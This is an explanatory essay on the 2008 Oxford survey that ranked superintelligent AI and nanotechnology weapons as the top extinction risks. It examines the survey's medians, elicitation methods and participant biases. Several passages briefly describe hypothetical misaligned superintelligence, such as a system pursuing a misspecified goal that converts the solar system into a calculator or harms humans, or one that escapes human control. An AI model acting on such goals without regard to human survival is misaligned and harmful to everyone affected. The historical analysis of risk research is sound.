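# Early expert surveys that ranked superintelligent AI among extinction risks, before 2015

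## Extinction risk and expert judgement before 2008

Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out within a stated period. Nobody can measure it directly, so researchers have tried to estimate it by asking knowledgeable people for numbers. In an early attempt in July 2008, two researchers at the University of Oxford gave a questionnaire to participants at a conference on global catastrophes. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported that superintelligent AI and weapons made by molecular nanotechnology, neither of which existed at the time, had tied as the most likely cause of extinction before 2100, ahead of war and disease.

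Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group that Bostrom, a philosopher, founded at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it was tiny, with three salaried researchers besides the director. AI was not yet its main subject, and the staff wrote a good deal about the ethics of human enhancement, partly because academic funders would pay for that. They also wrote about catastrophic risks and how to reason when evidence is thin. They did not hold their first AI conference until January 2011. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, four years after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Ough quotes the parting complaint of "increasing administrative headwinds" in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

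The 2008 conference ran from 17 to 20 July at Oxford's Saïd Business School. A notice of the event, the Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), lists nuclear terrorism, comets, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change and the insurance industry among the topics. It doesn't mention AI, although the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spoke about it on the last day. On the opening evening the organisers launched a book, also called *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković and published that month by Oxford University Press. Most of the conference speakers had written chapters, so the book is a good guide to how participants understood the terms in the questionnaire.

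### Catastrophe, existential catastrophe and extinction

In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) define a global catastrophic risk loosely as any risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion does not qualify, but a flu pandemic that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion does, even if it spares some region of the world. They deliberately leave the definition vague between those points. Global catastrophes have happened many times, including the Black Death, both world wars, and the influenza of 1918–1919, which killed at least 20 to 50 million people.

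An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity could not recover. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined the category as outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition includes futures in which people go on living but permanently lose most of what they might have become.

Bostrom would class a totalitarian world government that fell after ten years as endurable, however horrible; his own example is a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade. If the government never fell, it would be an existential catastrophe even though humanity was not extinct and billions of people might be alive under it. The economist Bryan Caplan took this possibility seriously in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book. He argued that totalitarian regimes have tended not to last because a dictator's successor sometimes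 turned out to be a reformer, and because the sight of freer countries made subjects discontented. Longer lives for dictators and brain scans to expose secret doubters might keep reformers from taking power, and a world government would have no freer neighbours.

Bostrom's wording refers to intelligent life from Earth rather than to humans, so it might not cover a case in which machines killed everyone and then built a flourishing civilisation of their own. Sandberg later described existential risk in terms of humanity going prematurely extinct or losing its long-term potential, which does cover that case. Under this description, existential catastrophe includes extinction, so an estimate of it should never be lower than an estimate of extinction from the same cause. The 2008 questionnaire asked only about extinction and two lower thresholds of harm, a million dead and a billion dead, so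 its answers would not have reflected the risk of a permanent dictatorship that killed fewer than a million people.

### Why researchers ask people

Asteroid impacts leave the kind of evidence risk analysts want. Craters record past impacts, and telescopes find the bodies still in orbit. Bostrom gives a rate of about one collision every half a million years for objects a kilometre or more across, which works out to a chance of about 0.02% per century. This is a frequentist probability, based on how often impacts have happened in the past.

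Human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases to count for extinction by war, an engineered virus or a machine. People can only examine the record if humanity has survived, and they could therefore never find a human extinction in it. Statisticians call this an observation selection effect, and it makes the lack of any past human extinction weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

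Researchers can sometimes estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster by breaking it into steps that do have precedents and multiplying their probabilities. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes how this method was applied to the much-disputed danger that laboratory work on influenza might start a pandemic. Two analyses used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that biosecurity then fails. Their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

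The probability of extinction has to be understood in the Bayesian, or subjective, sense, as a degree of belief that a person ought to revise as evidence comes in. A risk can be real in this sense even when the disaster is physically impossible. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people deciding whether to go ahead had to act on what they knew.

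Bostrom and Cirkovic defend relying on judgement of this kind. They argue that considering only the risks that suit rigorous methods would be "misplaced scientism" and would leave out many of the largest dangers. That is a fair reason to ask the question, but it does not make the answers more accurate. Twelve years later, Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources and found that 45% still relied at least in part on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. That 45% included every source that dealt with AI.

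### Ways of asking

Expert elicitation means asking people thought to know a subject for numerical judgements where data are missing. The simplest form is an informal survey, in which someone hands out a form, collects the guesses and reports the median, the middle answer when all are ranked. It involves no sampling plan, training, discussion or reward for being right. Sandberg and Bostrom call their survey informal and say they asked participants for a "best guess".

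It is reasonable to take the median of many guesses. If each person has some slight knowledge of the truth and their errors are independent, the errors tend to cancel as the group grows. But people who have read the same books and heard the same talks may all err in the same direction, and then a larger group makes the shared error look more certain instead of correcting it.

Roger Cooke's "classical" method is a more elaborate alternative to the raw average. It gives every expert test questions whose answers the organisers know or can easily find out, then gives more weight to the estimates of experts who do well. Several studies have found that this beats a plain average. Beard and colleagues point out that, for extinction, no test question resembles the real one closely enough to show who is good at answering it.

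In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, a panel of experts answers a set of questions remotely. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and asks those with extreme views to justify themselves. The experts then answer again, for two or more rounds. Ideally they converge because they have learned from one another, but they may also converge to avoid standing out. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a newer, related method that does not aim for consensus. Participants argue openly and then submit their final estimates in private.

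Follow-up questions alone can change what experts are prepared to estimate, and a form handed round a lecture theatre doesn't allow for them. Beard and colleagues recount how the researcher David Manheim asked infectious-disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and they disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim pressed them for a fundamental reason why not, then had them work out what properties such a disease would need, and got usable answers and reasonable agreement. One specialist still thought it impossible, but could now say why: public health services would always respond well enough.

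Forecasting tournaments score predictions against what happens. The Good Judgement Project recruited more than 2,000 people to forecast world events and graded them by the Brier score, where lower is better. In its usual form, this is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all questions. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. The consistently best performers, known as superforecasters, did better than specialists and professional intelligence analysts. However, their advantage shrank markedly on questions more than twelve months ahead, and a question asked in 2008 about 2100 is about an outcome ninety-two years away. Prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes for profit, are also poorly suited to questions about extinction, because nobody could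 collect on a correct bet that it would happen. The forecasting site Metaculus cannot reward such a prediction either, so it asks users to answer its question on human extinction "in good faith".

Beard and colleagues informally graded these methods on several criteria, rating simple surveys medium for rigour and low for handling uncertainty. Delphi and related methods did better on both but are harder to run, and as of 2020 nobody had used Delphi to quantify existential risk. Superforecasters first estimated existential risk at scale in a 2022 tournament.

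### Superintelligent AI and molecular nanotechnology

The 2008 questionnaire named superintelligent AI without defining it. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper from before 2000, gives the definition that was standard in Bostrom's circle, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a program that excels only at chess does not qualify.

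Much of the worry concerned how such a system might arise. Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) briefly describes a scenario in which a sufficiently advanced program designs a smarter version of itself, that version designs a smarter one still, and each cycle takes less time than the one before. This "intelligence explosion" could be over in weeks or even hours. A person could accept this claim about the speed of the process and still expect it to start a long time from now.

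In the usual account, the danger comes from mistakes by a superintelligence's builders rather than from malice. Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 book treats a superintelligence as an enormously powerful process for bringing about whatever its goals specify, and describes two ways its builders could fail. They might choose a goal that sounds good but is terrible, or choose a good goal and make a mistake in coding it. In 2002, Bostrom had given the example of a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The book's editors thought that a disaster of this kind would have few intermediate outcomes, leaving humanity either completely safe or doomed. They added that a superintelligence with the right goals could remove many of the other risks in the book.

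The word "nanotechnology" now usually means something other than molecular nanotechnology. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who wrote the chapter on molecular nanotechnology, distinguished molecular manufacturing from existing nanoscale technologies, in which they saw no new global catastrophic risk. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had popularised the idea of molecular manufacturing in the 1980s. In a "nanofactory", millions of microscopic tools under computer control would add molecules to a workpiece at exact positions, building objects precise to the atom. A nanofactory could also build another nanofactory, so capacity would double with each round of copying, and thirty rounds would turn one factory into about a billion.

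Cheap production on that scale would extend to weapons. Phoenix and Treder were most concerned about a global war fought with such weapons and domination by governments that possessed them. Bostrom stressed that the technology would be hard to police because, unlike nuclear weapons, it requires no rare isotopes or large, conspicuous plants. He also relayed an argument that rival powers would have strong reasons to strike first. Another danger was replicators, machines the size of bacteria that copy themselves out of organic matter and might consume the biosphere. Bostrom worried more about someone releasing them on purpose than about their accidental escape, the "gray goo" scenario.

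The editors put the risk at the time of writing at virtually zero for both technologies, for the simple reason that neither existed. Anyone who guessed at the chance of extinction from AI before 2100 was therefore making two guesses at once: whether somebody would build a superintelligence in time, and how likely it would then be to kill everyone. The latter is a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given another, and the overall figure is the product:

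P(extinction from AI) = P(superintelligence by 2100) × P(extinction from AI, given superintelligence by 2100)

A participant who thought superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving, and a 10% chance of ending humanity if it did, would write down 5%. Another who thought it had a 10% chance of arriving, and a 50% chance of ending humanity if it did, would also write down 5%, so their answers would not show this difference in their views.

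## The 2008 Oxford survey and its results

Sandberg and Bostrom published the answers in a five-page technical report, which the website for Bostrom and Cirkovic's book lists as the first research report the Future of Humanity Institute issued. The report is mostly a table and a set of charts. In the accompanying text, they mention some weaknesses of the survey and summarise the open-ended responses.

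### What participants had to estimate

Sandberg and Bostrom did not print the survey form, so the row labels in their table are the best guide to its wording. The eight risks were molecular nanotechnology weapons, superintelligent AI, all wars (including civil wars), engineered pandemics, nuclear wars, nanotechnology accidents, natural pandemics and nuclear terrorism. For each one, participants estimated the chance of at least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths, and human extinction. They estimated the overall risk of extinction in a separate question.

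The labels define the death toll in two ways. For both kinds of pandemic and for nanotechnology accidents, participants judged the number killed in "the single biggest" event. For wars, nuclear wars, nuclear terrorism and AI, they judged the total killed, and the label for nanotechnology weapons seems to mean a total as well. A total can pass a given threshold more easily than a single event can. Wars could pass the lowest threshold by killing about 11,000 people a year until 2100, while two natural pandemics that killed 600,000 people each would not.

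The time frame later caused some confusion, because only the row for overall extinction contains the words "prior to 2100". Beard and colleagues wrote that the predictions for individual risks had no time frame, but Aird (2020), who compiled a public database of existential risk estimates, disputes this. Aird is probably right, since Sandberg and Bostrom's opening sentence applies "before 2100" to the whole survey.

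### The median answers

The rows below are in the order in which Sandberg and Bostrom printed them.

| Risk | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
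| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Overall risk of extinction before 2100 | n/a | n/a | 19% |

Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take these results "with a grain of salt", citing blank answers and several likely biases. Sandberg was blunter in a blog post a few days after the conference, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), where he wrote that just asking people for likelihoods invites "cognitive biases, politics and mixing up probability with concern". Mixing up probability with concern matters a good deal for AI, because someone who found hostile superintelligence especially frightening might have given it a high probability for that reason, and the form had no way to show this.

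### How the ranking changes with the threshold

Sandberg and Bostrom sorted their table by the extinction column, which puts nanotechnology weapons and AI at the top. Sorting by either of the other columns gives a different order. The table below ranks each risk at all three thresholds, with an equals sign for ties. The last column divides the extinction median by the median for a billion deaths.

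| Risk | Place at 1 million dead | Place at 1 billion dead | Place at extinction | Extinction median ÷ billion-dead median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 7 | =5 | =1 | 100% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 5 | =2 | =1 | 50% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 8 | =7 | 6 | 50% |
| Engineered pandemic | =3 | =2 | 4 | 20% |
| All wars | 1 | 1 | 3 | about 13% |
| Nuclear wars | =3 | =2 | 5 | 10% |
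| Nuclear terrorism | 6 | =7 | 8 | 3% |
| Natural pandemic | 2 | =5 | 7 | 1% |

Ranked by median estimate, AI comes seventh of eight risks at a million deaths, below nuclear terrorism and above only a nanotechnology accident. It ties for fifth with natural pandemics at a billion deaths and ties for first at extinction. Natural pandemics fall from second place at a million deaths to seventh at extinction. Using the same respondents' answers, a health ministry planning for disasters that kill millions could reasonably put AI near the bottom of its list, while someone concerned only with human survival could put it at the top.

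Nanotechnology weapons and AI top the extinction column at 5% each, followed by all wars at 4%, but their order could have changed if a few respondents had answered differently. The difference between AI and natural pandemics is much larger, a factor of a hundred.

Bostrom drew a similar line between familiar and future dangers when he discussed the conference in EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*. He ranked nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, pandemics, despotism and economic collapse high among near- to mid-term catastrophes, and treated the risks of powerful new technologies such as advanced nanotechnology separately. In *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, Sandberg listed the top existential concerns at the conference as bioweapons, nanoweapons, superintelligence and "other bangs", meaning extinction events nobody has thought of yet. He considered these risks low in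 2008 but likely to grow. He listed bioweapons first, though engineered pandemics came only fourth in the survey's extinction column.

### From a billion deaths to extinction

In 2008 a billion people were about 15% of the world's population, so a disaster could pass the second threshold and leave most of humanity alive. Extinction, on the other hand, would almost certainly involve a billion deaths. For one person with consistent beliefs, this gives a simple formula:

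P(extinction, given a billion deaths) = P(extinction) ÷ P(a billion deaths)

Someone who gave a 10% chance that nuclear war would kill at least a billion people, and a 1% chance that it would cause human extinction, would imply that one in ten wars that deadly would cause extinction.

Dividing the medians in the same way gives 10% for nuclear war, 1% for a natural pandemic and 100% for AI. This suggests that AI ranked high because participants thought an AI disaster on that scale would almost always cause extinction. They do not seem to have thought such a disaster especially likely, since their median probability of a billion deaths was half as high for AI as for nuclear war. If AI's ratio had been the same as nuclear war's, its extinction median would have been 0.5%, the same as for a nanotechnology accident.

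The pattern roughly fits Bostrom and Cirkovic's view that a failure with superintelligence would have few intermediate outcomes. However, the median probability of AI killing at least a billion people is half that of it killing at least a million, so participants apparently allowed for AI disasters with death tolls between those figures.

The AI figures also look unusual when compared with a pattern Sandberg described in his blog post. Many kinds of disaster follow a power law, in which every tenfold increase in the death toll cuts the probability by the same factor. Earthquakes probably have a cut-off, because even the worst are local, but wars could in principle kill everyone. For natural pandemics, the survey medians fall from 60% for a million deaths to 5% for a billion, so each tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by about 2.3. The world had roughly 6.7 billion people in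 2008, a little less than one further tenfold increase. If the same law held up to extinction, the extinction median would have been about 2.5%. It was 0.05%, fifty times lower, as one would expect if participants thought the last survivors of a pandemic much harder to kill than the first billion victims. For AI, the same calculation gives an extinction median of about 4%, and the actual figure was slightly higher.

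ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across the wide range of environments they inhabit. A natural pandemic would have to reach nearly everybody and kill or sterilise nearly all of them, and he knows of no credible account of how that could happen. He also thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. One group of modellers he cites estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, while another expects much less smoke and milder effects. He sees a more direct route to extinction from AI with badly matched goals, which might alter the Earth's environment on a large scale without regard to human survival.

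ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that many research leaders consider this highly unlikely. His review suggests that the pattern in the 2008 answers has lasted, but it isn't independent confirmation, because he cites the survey.

### Why the ratios are only suggestive

The ratio of two medians may not reflect what most respondents believed. Suppose three people answer the AI questions. The first gives 1% for a billion deaths and 0.1% for extinction, the second gives 5% for both, and the third gives 40% and 5%. The median answer to each question is 5%, so the ratio is 100%. Yet only the second person thinks a billion deaths from AI would certainly mean extinction. The first puts the chance at 10% and the third at 12.5%.

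Beard and colleagues warn of the same problem when a group's median probability that superintelligence will be built is multiplied by its median probability that superintelligence would then end humanity. The product can differ substantially from the group's median for extinction by superintelligence. Blank answers also mean that the two columns in the 2008 survey may not summarise exactly the same people. Rounding could have affected the answers too, because many people guess in round numbers, and a participant who thought that 80% of the worst AI disasters would end in extinction would have had to write 4% beside 5%.

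Finding someone's conditional probability requires asking for it. Aird records an interview in which the philosopher Toby Ord gave conditional probabilities for existential catastrophe over the following century. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5% and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at 2%, for 0.1% overall. For AI, he gave a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity and a 20% chance that humanity would then fail to keep control of its future, for 10% overall.

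Ord's 2% for nuclear war is well below the survey's ratio of 10%, but the comparison is loose because a full-scale war is not quite the same condition as a billion deaths. Aird's database also includes an estimate from Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 paper on nuclear winter. He put the chance that nobody would survive the paper's scenario with 150 million tonnes of smoke at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Aird thinks this is the probability if such a war happened, but isn't certain. If that reading is correct, the survey medians imply a far more pessimistic view of nuclear war than Oman's.

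Ord's 20% for AI is the chance of catastrophe if superintelligence exists, and the survey has no equivalent figure. The survey's 100% applies to AI disasters that have already killed a billion people. Sandberg and Bostrom reported no estimate of whether superintelligence would exist by 2100, so the low 10% median for a million deaths could reflect doubts that it would arrive or that it would be dangerous.

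### Risks the participants added

Sandberg and Bostrom did not intend their eight risks to include all the biggest ones, and they invited participants to add others. Several people suggested a totalitarian world government, disasters caused by climate change, ecological or resource crises, and "other risks", including unknowable ones. The remaining suggestions were more varied:

- asteroid or comet impacts
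- contamination brought back by space probes
- electromagnetic pulses, which can disable electronics
- high-tech attacks by weaker opponents on societies that depend on fragile computer systems
- genocide and democide (a government's killing of its own people)
- physics research
- bad crisis management and declining quality assurance

Sandberg and Bostrom give no probabilities for any of these, so none of them could enter the ranking.

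In *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, his account of the conference, Sandberg wrote that global dictatorship should not be discounted, particularly if highly disruptive technologies appeared. He thought climate change would worsen other risks but was far milder than most of the disasters under discussion. He said nobody took physics disasters seriously, though at least one participant had evidently written them on the form.

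Sandberg also argued for worrying about unknown risks. Astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations, and one possible explanation is that disasters destroy them. If so, he argued, those disasters must be very large and hard to predict, even for a civilisation that suspects they are coming. This argument depends on disasters explaining the silence, and nobody knows whether they do.

### Advice to policymakers

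The form also asked what participants would recommend to policymakers. The most specific recommendations in Sandberg and Bostrom's summary concern nuclear weapons, although the median estimate for extinction by nuclear war was only 1%. Several participants argued for disarmament, or at least for reducing arsenals below the size that could cause an existential catastrophe. They also wanted smaller stocks of highly enriched uranium and safeguards against accidental launch. This focus is understandable because warheads are familiar and people know how to dismantle them, and because participants rated nuclear war well above AI at the two lower thresholds.

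Participants discussed international governance of biotechnology, with laws and enforcement. They also discussed a global body to study and act on catastrophic risks, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They showed much interest in defences against the misuse of biotechnology, and in unbiased early detection of threats ranging from asteroids to groups with weapons of mass destruction. Other suggestions included more research on computer security, changes in energy use, and preparation for broad categories of disaster instead of individual types.

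Some participants recommended building refuges. In *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, Sandberg imagined isolated underground communities with the equipment to return to the surface after a disaster. He thought they might greatly improve the chances of human survival, but would be politically difficult because their costs would be visible and they would mostly do nothing visibly useful. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed a market in refuge places. Its prices would show how much danger people thought they were in, and the buyers would be a partly random sample of the population. Sandberg wondered whether it might be better simply to ensure that remote nomadic peoples stayed self-sufficient. Either measure might help some people survive a nuclear winter or a pandemic, but it is harder to see how it would protect anyone from a superintelligence.

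Participants disagreed about what to do with AI, nanotechnology and the enhancement of human cognition. Some proposed that governments avoid funding these technologies. Others wanted crash programmes to develop them, so that they would be in the right hands, researchers would understand their dangers, and people could use them against other catastrophic risks. Sandberg and Bostrom do not report how many people took each side.

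## Who was asked, and in what sense they were experts

The weight the medians deserve depends partly on who answered the survey. Sandberg and Bostrom refer only to "participants", without giving their number or fields. In an appendix they plotted every answer as a grey dot, moving the dots slightly apart so that readers could distinguish them. Counting the dots would show roughly how many people answered each question, but not how many received a form and ignored it. Sandberg's blog post gives no attendance figure, and neither do the accounts that a journalist, a delegate and another speaker published that month. The closest is a description in *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, an article in the American magazine Reason, whose science correspondent, Ronald Bailey, saw a "small, and rather dapper audience" at the opening lecture.

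Some people at the conference had no special knowledge of any risk on the survey form. The website for Bostrom and Cirkovic's book had an open registration link, and the official conference notice distinguishes the "leading experts" who lectured from the "delegates" who came for an overview. One delegate, David Wood, worked for the smartphone company Symbian, where his job was to spot trends that might surprise its managers. In *Rationally considering the end of the world* (2008), Wood writes that he booked time off work to attend. He doesn't mention the survey, but he could easily have answered it.

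The best list of names comes from a workshop on government policy that many of the participants attended on 21 July, the day after the conference closed. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008) lists 28 people, 17 of whom had lectured at the conference or organised it. The others included two civil servants, an investment manager and the Oxford economist Paul Klemperer. The workshop's recommendations to the British government covered nuclear material, biotechnology and adaptation to climate change, but not AI or nanotechnology, although the conference's speakers on both subjects were there.

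### The lecture programme

The speakers are much easier to identify than the audience. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* lists 21 lectures by 24 people, grouped here by subject.

| Subject | Lectures | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| How people reason about catastrophe | 5 | Wiener; Yudkowsky; Hughes; Rayner; Hillerbrand, Ord and Sandberg |
| Space and cosmology | 4 | Dar; Napier; Morrison; Adams |
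| Nuclear war and nuclear terrorism | 2 | Cirincione; Potter and Ackerman |
| Pandemics and biotechnology | 2 | Oxford; Nouri |
| Superintelligent AI | 1 | Yudkowsky |
| Molecular nanotechnology | 1 | Treder and Phoenix |
| Climate change | 1 | Frame |
| Particle physics | 1 | Mangano |
| Insurance | 1 | Taylor |
| Social collapse | 1 | Hanson |
| Ecological and human diversity | 1 | Wills |
| Population and environment (keynote) | 1 | Tickell |

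Space had more lectures than any other physical hazard, but the questionnaire had no row for asteroids or exploding stars. Any astronomer who filled it in was therefore guessing about other people's subjects on every question, as were the specialists in climate and particle physics. There was one lecture each on AI, nuclear war, nuclear terrorism and each kind of pandemic, and none on war in general, which ranked third for extinction risk.

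Yudkowsky spoke about AI on Sunday, the last morning of the conference. After a coffee break, Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology spoke about molecular manufacturing. The two risks that tied for first place were the subjects of these consecutive lectures. The Future of Humanity Institute dates the survey only to "during the conference", so the participants may have answered before or after that morning. If they answered on Friday, most of them would have had to rely on what they already believed, but by Sunday afternoon AI and nanotechnology would have been fresh in their minds. Sandberg and Bostrom listed the availability heuristic, the habit of judging things likelier when they come easily to mind, among the survey's probable biases.

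### What the speakers told them

Bailey gives the fullest account of these lectures in Reason's *The End of Humanity*. He disclosed that the Future of Humanity Institute was covering his travel expenses and had placed no conditions on his reporting.

According to Bailey, the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism acknowledged that neither could cause human extinction, whereas AI and nanotechnology could. Joseph Cirincione, president of the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, estimated that 105 to 230 million Americans and 28 to 56 million Russians would die immediately if the two countries fired most of their arsenals. That is at most 286 million people, not counting deaths from any famine that followed.

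Yudkowsky argued that an AI might think a million times faster than a person, doing a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He expected an intelligence explosion to follow, with no final battle and nowhere to hide, and he thought the AI's builders would get only one attempt. "Success mitigates lots of risks," Bailey quotes him as saying. "Failure kills you immediately." Yudkowsky wanted more mathematical research on how to make an AI friendly, which Bailey called a somewhat self-serving recommendation because Yudkowsky worked at an institute devoted to the problem.

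Treder and Phoenix gave much the same warnings about weapons as in their book chapter, and Phoenix thought attack looked easier than defence. But in Bailey's account, Treder stressed the danger of a world dictatorship in which "we could all be enslaved", which would not necessarily cause extinction. Bailey defined an existential risk as one that could cause extinction, and his report of this lecture doesn't clearly describe how that would happen.

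Bailey also overstates the contrast for nuclear war. In *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), Cirincione called ballistic missile arsenals a "smaller, though still deadly, threat to the survival of mankind", and warned that as few as 100 nuclear weapons might cause a nuclear winter and widespread starvation. Bailey's contrast is better supported for terrorism. Tickell records that William Potter, who directed a nuclear non-proliferation centre in California, told the policy workshop he found it implausible that terrorists could threaten humanity with extinction by nuclear means in the near term.

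Michael Brooks attended the same conference and wrote a cheerful story about it for New Scientist, which a newsgroup user, Sir Frederick (2008), reposted in *Bad News*. Brooks wrote that humanity "may never have been safer". David Morrison of NASA told him that no asteroid like the one that ended the Cretaceous period was on its way. Ali Nouri, a biosecurity researcher at Princeton, thought bioterrorism was becoming less likely because a centralised, automated industry would detect orders for dangerous pathogens. The virologist John Oxford regarded bird flu as a real threat but believed governments were well prepared. Brooks put AI and nanotechnology in a separate group of threats that nobody could yet quantify.

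Specialists in existing dangers were mostly reassuring about them, while the speakers on AI and nanotechnology had no record of safe management to cite. An audience that believed every lecturer would have given estimates similar to those in the survey's extinction column. If that happened, the estimate for AI depended heavily on one man's argument, regardless of how many people responded.

The participants didn't simply believe every lecturer, though. Despite Nouri's optimism, they gave extinction from an engineered pandemic a median probability forty times that of extinction from a natural one. Their 19% median for extinction from all causes is also hard to reconcile with Brooks's report. Perhaps the lecturers were more hopeful than the audience, or perhaps Brooks picked the hopeful ones. Sandberg wrote in *Yaaay! We're doomed!* that practically all the disputes at the meeting concerned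 probability of some kind.

### Three kinds of expertise

An expert on extinction risk might know one hazard well, compare catastrophes of every kind, or make forecasts that tend to come true. Many people at the conference knew one hazard well, a few compared hazards, and nobody had a published forecasting record.

Knowledge of one hazard helps with one or two rows of the questionnaire. Oxford was an expert on influenza and Potter on stolen uranium, but each was an educated layman on the other rows. Expertise on AI was very scarce. Yudkowsky was the only lecturer from an organisation devoted to it, and he worked on how to make a future superintelligence safe. Pollsters did not ask researchers who build AI systems about AI until later surveys.

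Specialists may know little about whether a disaster in their own field would cause extinction. A virologist can judge how far a disease will spread, but the last column of the questionnaire concerned whether anyone would survive. Robin Hanson argued in his abstract that this depends on how much people vary in their resistance to a disaster. If they vary little, a disaster slightly worse than one that kills most people would kill everyone. If they vary a lot, a few might live through much worse, and he bases his case for building refuges on this possibility. Expertise in virology or arms control does not settle how much people's resistance varies.

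People who compare risks have a better claim to rank them than people who study only one. Bostrom pointed out in his opening talk that volcanic super-eruptions, asteroid strikes and nuclear wars could all cool the planet disastrously, so someone who studies one of them learns something about the others. Governments also have limited money and must choose between risks, and someone who knows only about asteroids cannot help them choose. After three days of lectures, the delegates had probably heard more about the full range of catastrophes than almost anyone else.

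The study of catastrophic risk as a whole had barely begun. Bostrom thought the Oxford conference might be the first to cover the whole range, and Sandberg wrote afterwards that the field had "a rough map" and few studies. The people who knew the field best also knew one another. Hughes (2008) explains in *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* that the organisers wanted to bring together contributors to their book. Hughes ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a small think tank with which Bostrom, Cirkovic and Treder were also affiliated. Four of the 24 lecturers had posts at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Hanson and Yudkowsky ran a blog together. Friends and colleagues can disagree, but they are likely to share some of their mistakes.

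Sandberg and Bostrom did not test anyone's forecasting accuracy or ask for past predictions. The lecturer whose profession came closest to forecasting was Peter Taylor, a consultant to the insurance market Lloyd's of London who also worked at Bostrom's institute. Insurers put prices on probabilities and lose money when they are wrong. Taylor told Brooks that insurers refused to cover the worst accidents with biotechnology or nanotechnology because they had "no way of estimating what the frequency or severity of losses might be". Participants at the same conference nevertheless put a figure on the chance that a nanotechnology accident would end humanity. Setting a premium requires a more reliable estimate than a best guess, but the insurers' refusal shows how little evidence there was to base a guess on.

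Some participants clearly knew about better methods. The next day's policy workshop advised governments to assess catastrophic risks with prediction markets, the Delphi method and peer review, and to watch for distortion by institutional agendas and cognitive biases. John Tesh of the Cabinet Office described how the British government was compiling its first National Risk Register. Officials, who were looking only five years ahead, had asked about 100 people across government which risks to include, then worked with the same group towards a consensus. The organisers of the 2022 tournament later recruited specialists and superforecasters as separate groups, which let them compare knowledge of a subject with proven skill at prediction (*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*).

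### Did the conference attract pessimists?

People who spend a weekend at a conference on the end of the world may already think it fairly likely. If so, the survey sampled people at one extreme of opinion, which could have changed the result greatly. For example, if 80 out of 100 equally well-informed people put the risk of extinction at 2% and the other 20 put it at 20%, the median estimate is 2%. If half of the more worried group attend but only one in twenty of the others do, the audience has ten people who estimate 20% and four who estimate 2%, so its median is 20%.

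Two of the speakers discussed why people study or believe in catastrophes. Dave Frame, a climate researcher at Oxford, said that policy, publishing and funding gave researchers disproportionately strong incentives to study catastrophes instead of likelier, duller problems. The sociologist Steve Rayner argued that people's social values help to explain how readily they believe in catastrophe. According to Sandberg's summary, Rayner's theory links egalitarian groups with this belief and competitive individualists with its absence. A conference might therefore select people for their values as well as their knowledge. In 2021, *Democratising Risk*, by Cremer and Kemp, who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes that study extinction risk, still called for the field to become more diverse.

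However, most of the lecturers were not AI specialists. They had made their careers in asteroids, disease, nuclear weapons and other subjects, and had no obvious motive to promote a rival danger. Yet the median estimate for AI was more than a quarter of the median for extinction from all causes. The participants' high estimates may also reflect knowledge, since they had at least had the opportunity to hear the arguments, while people who dismiss the idea of dangerous AI have often not thought about it for long.

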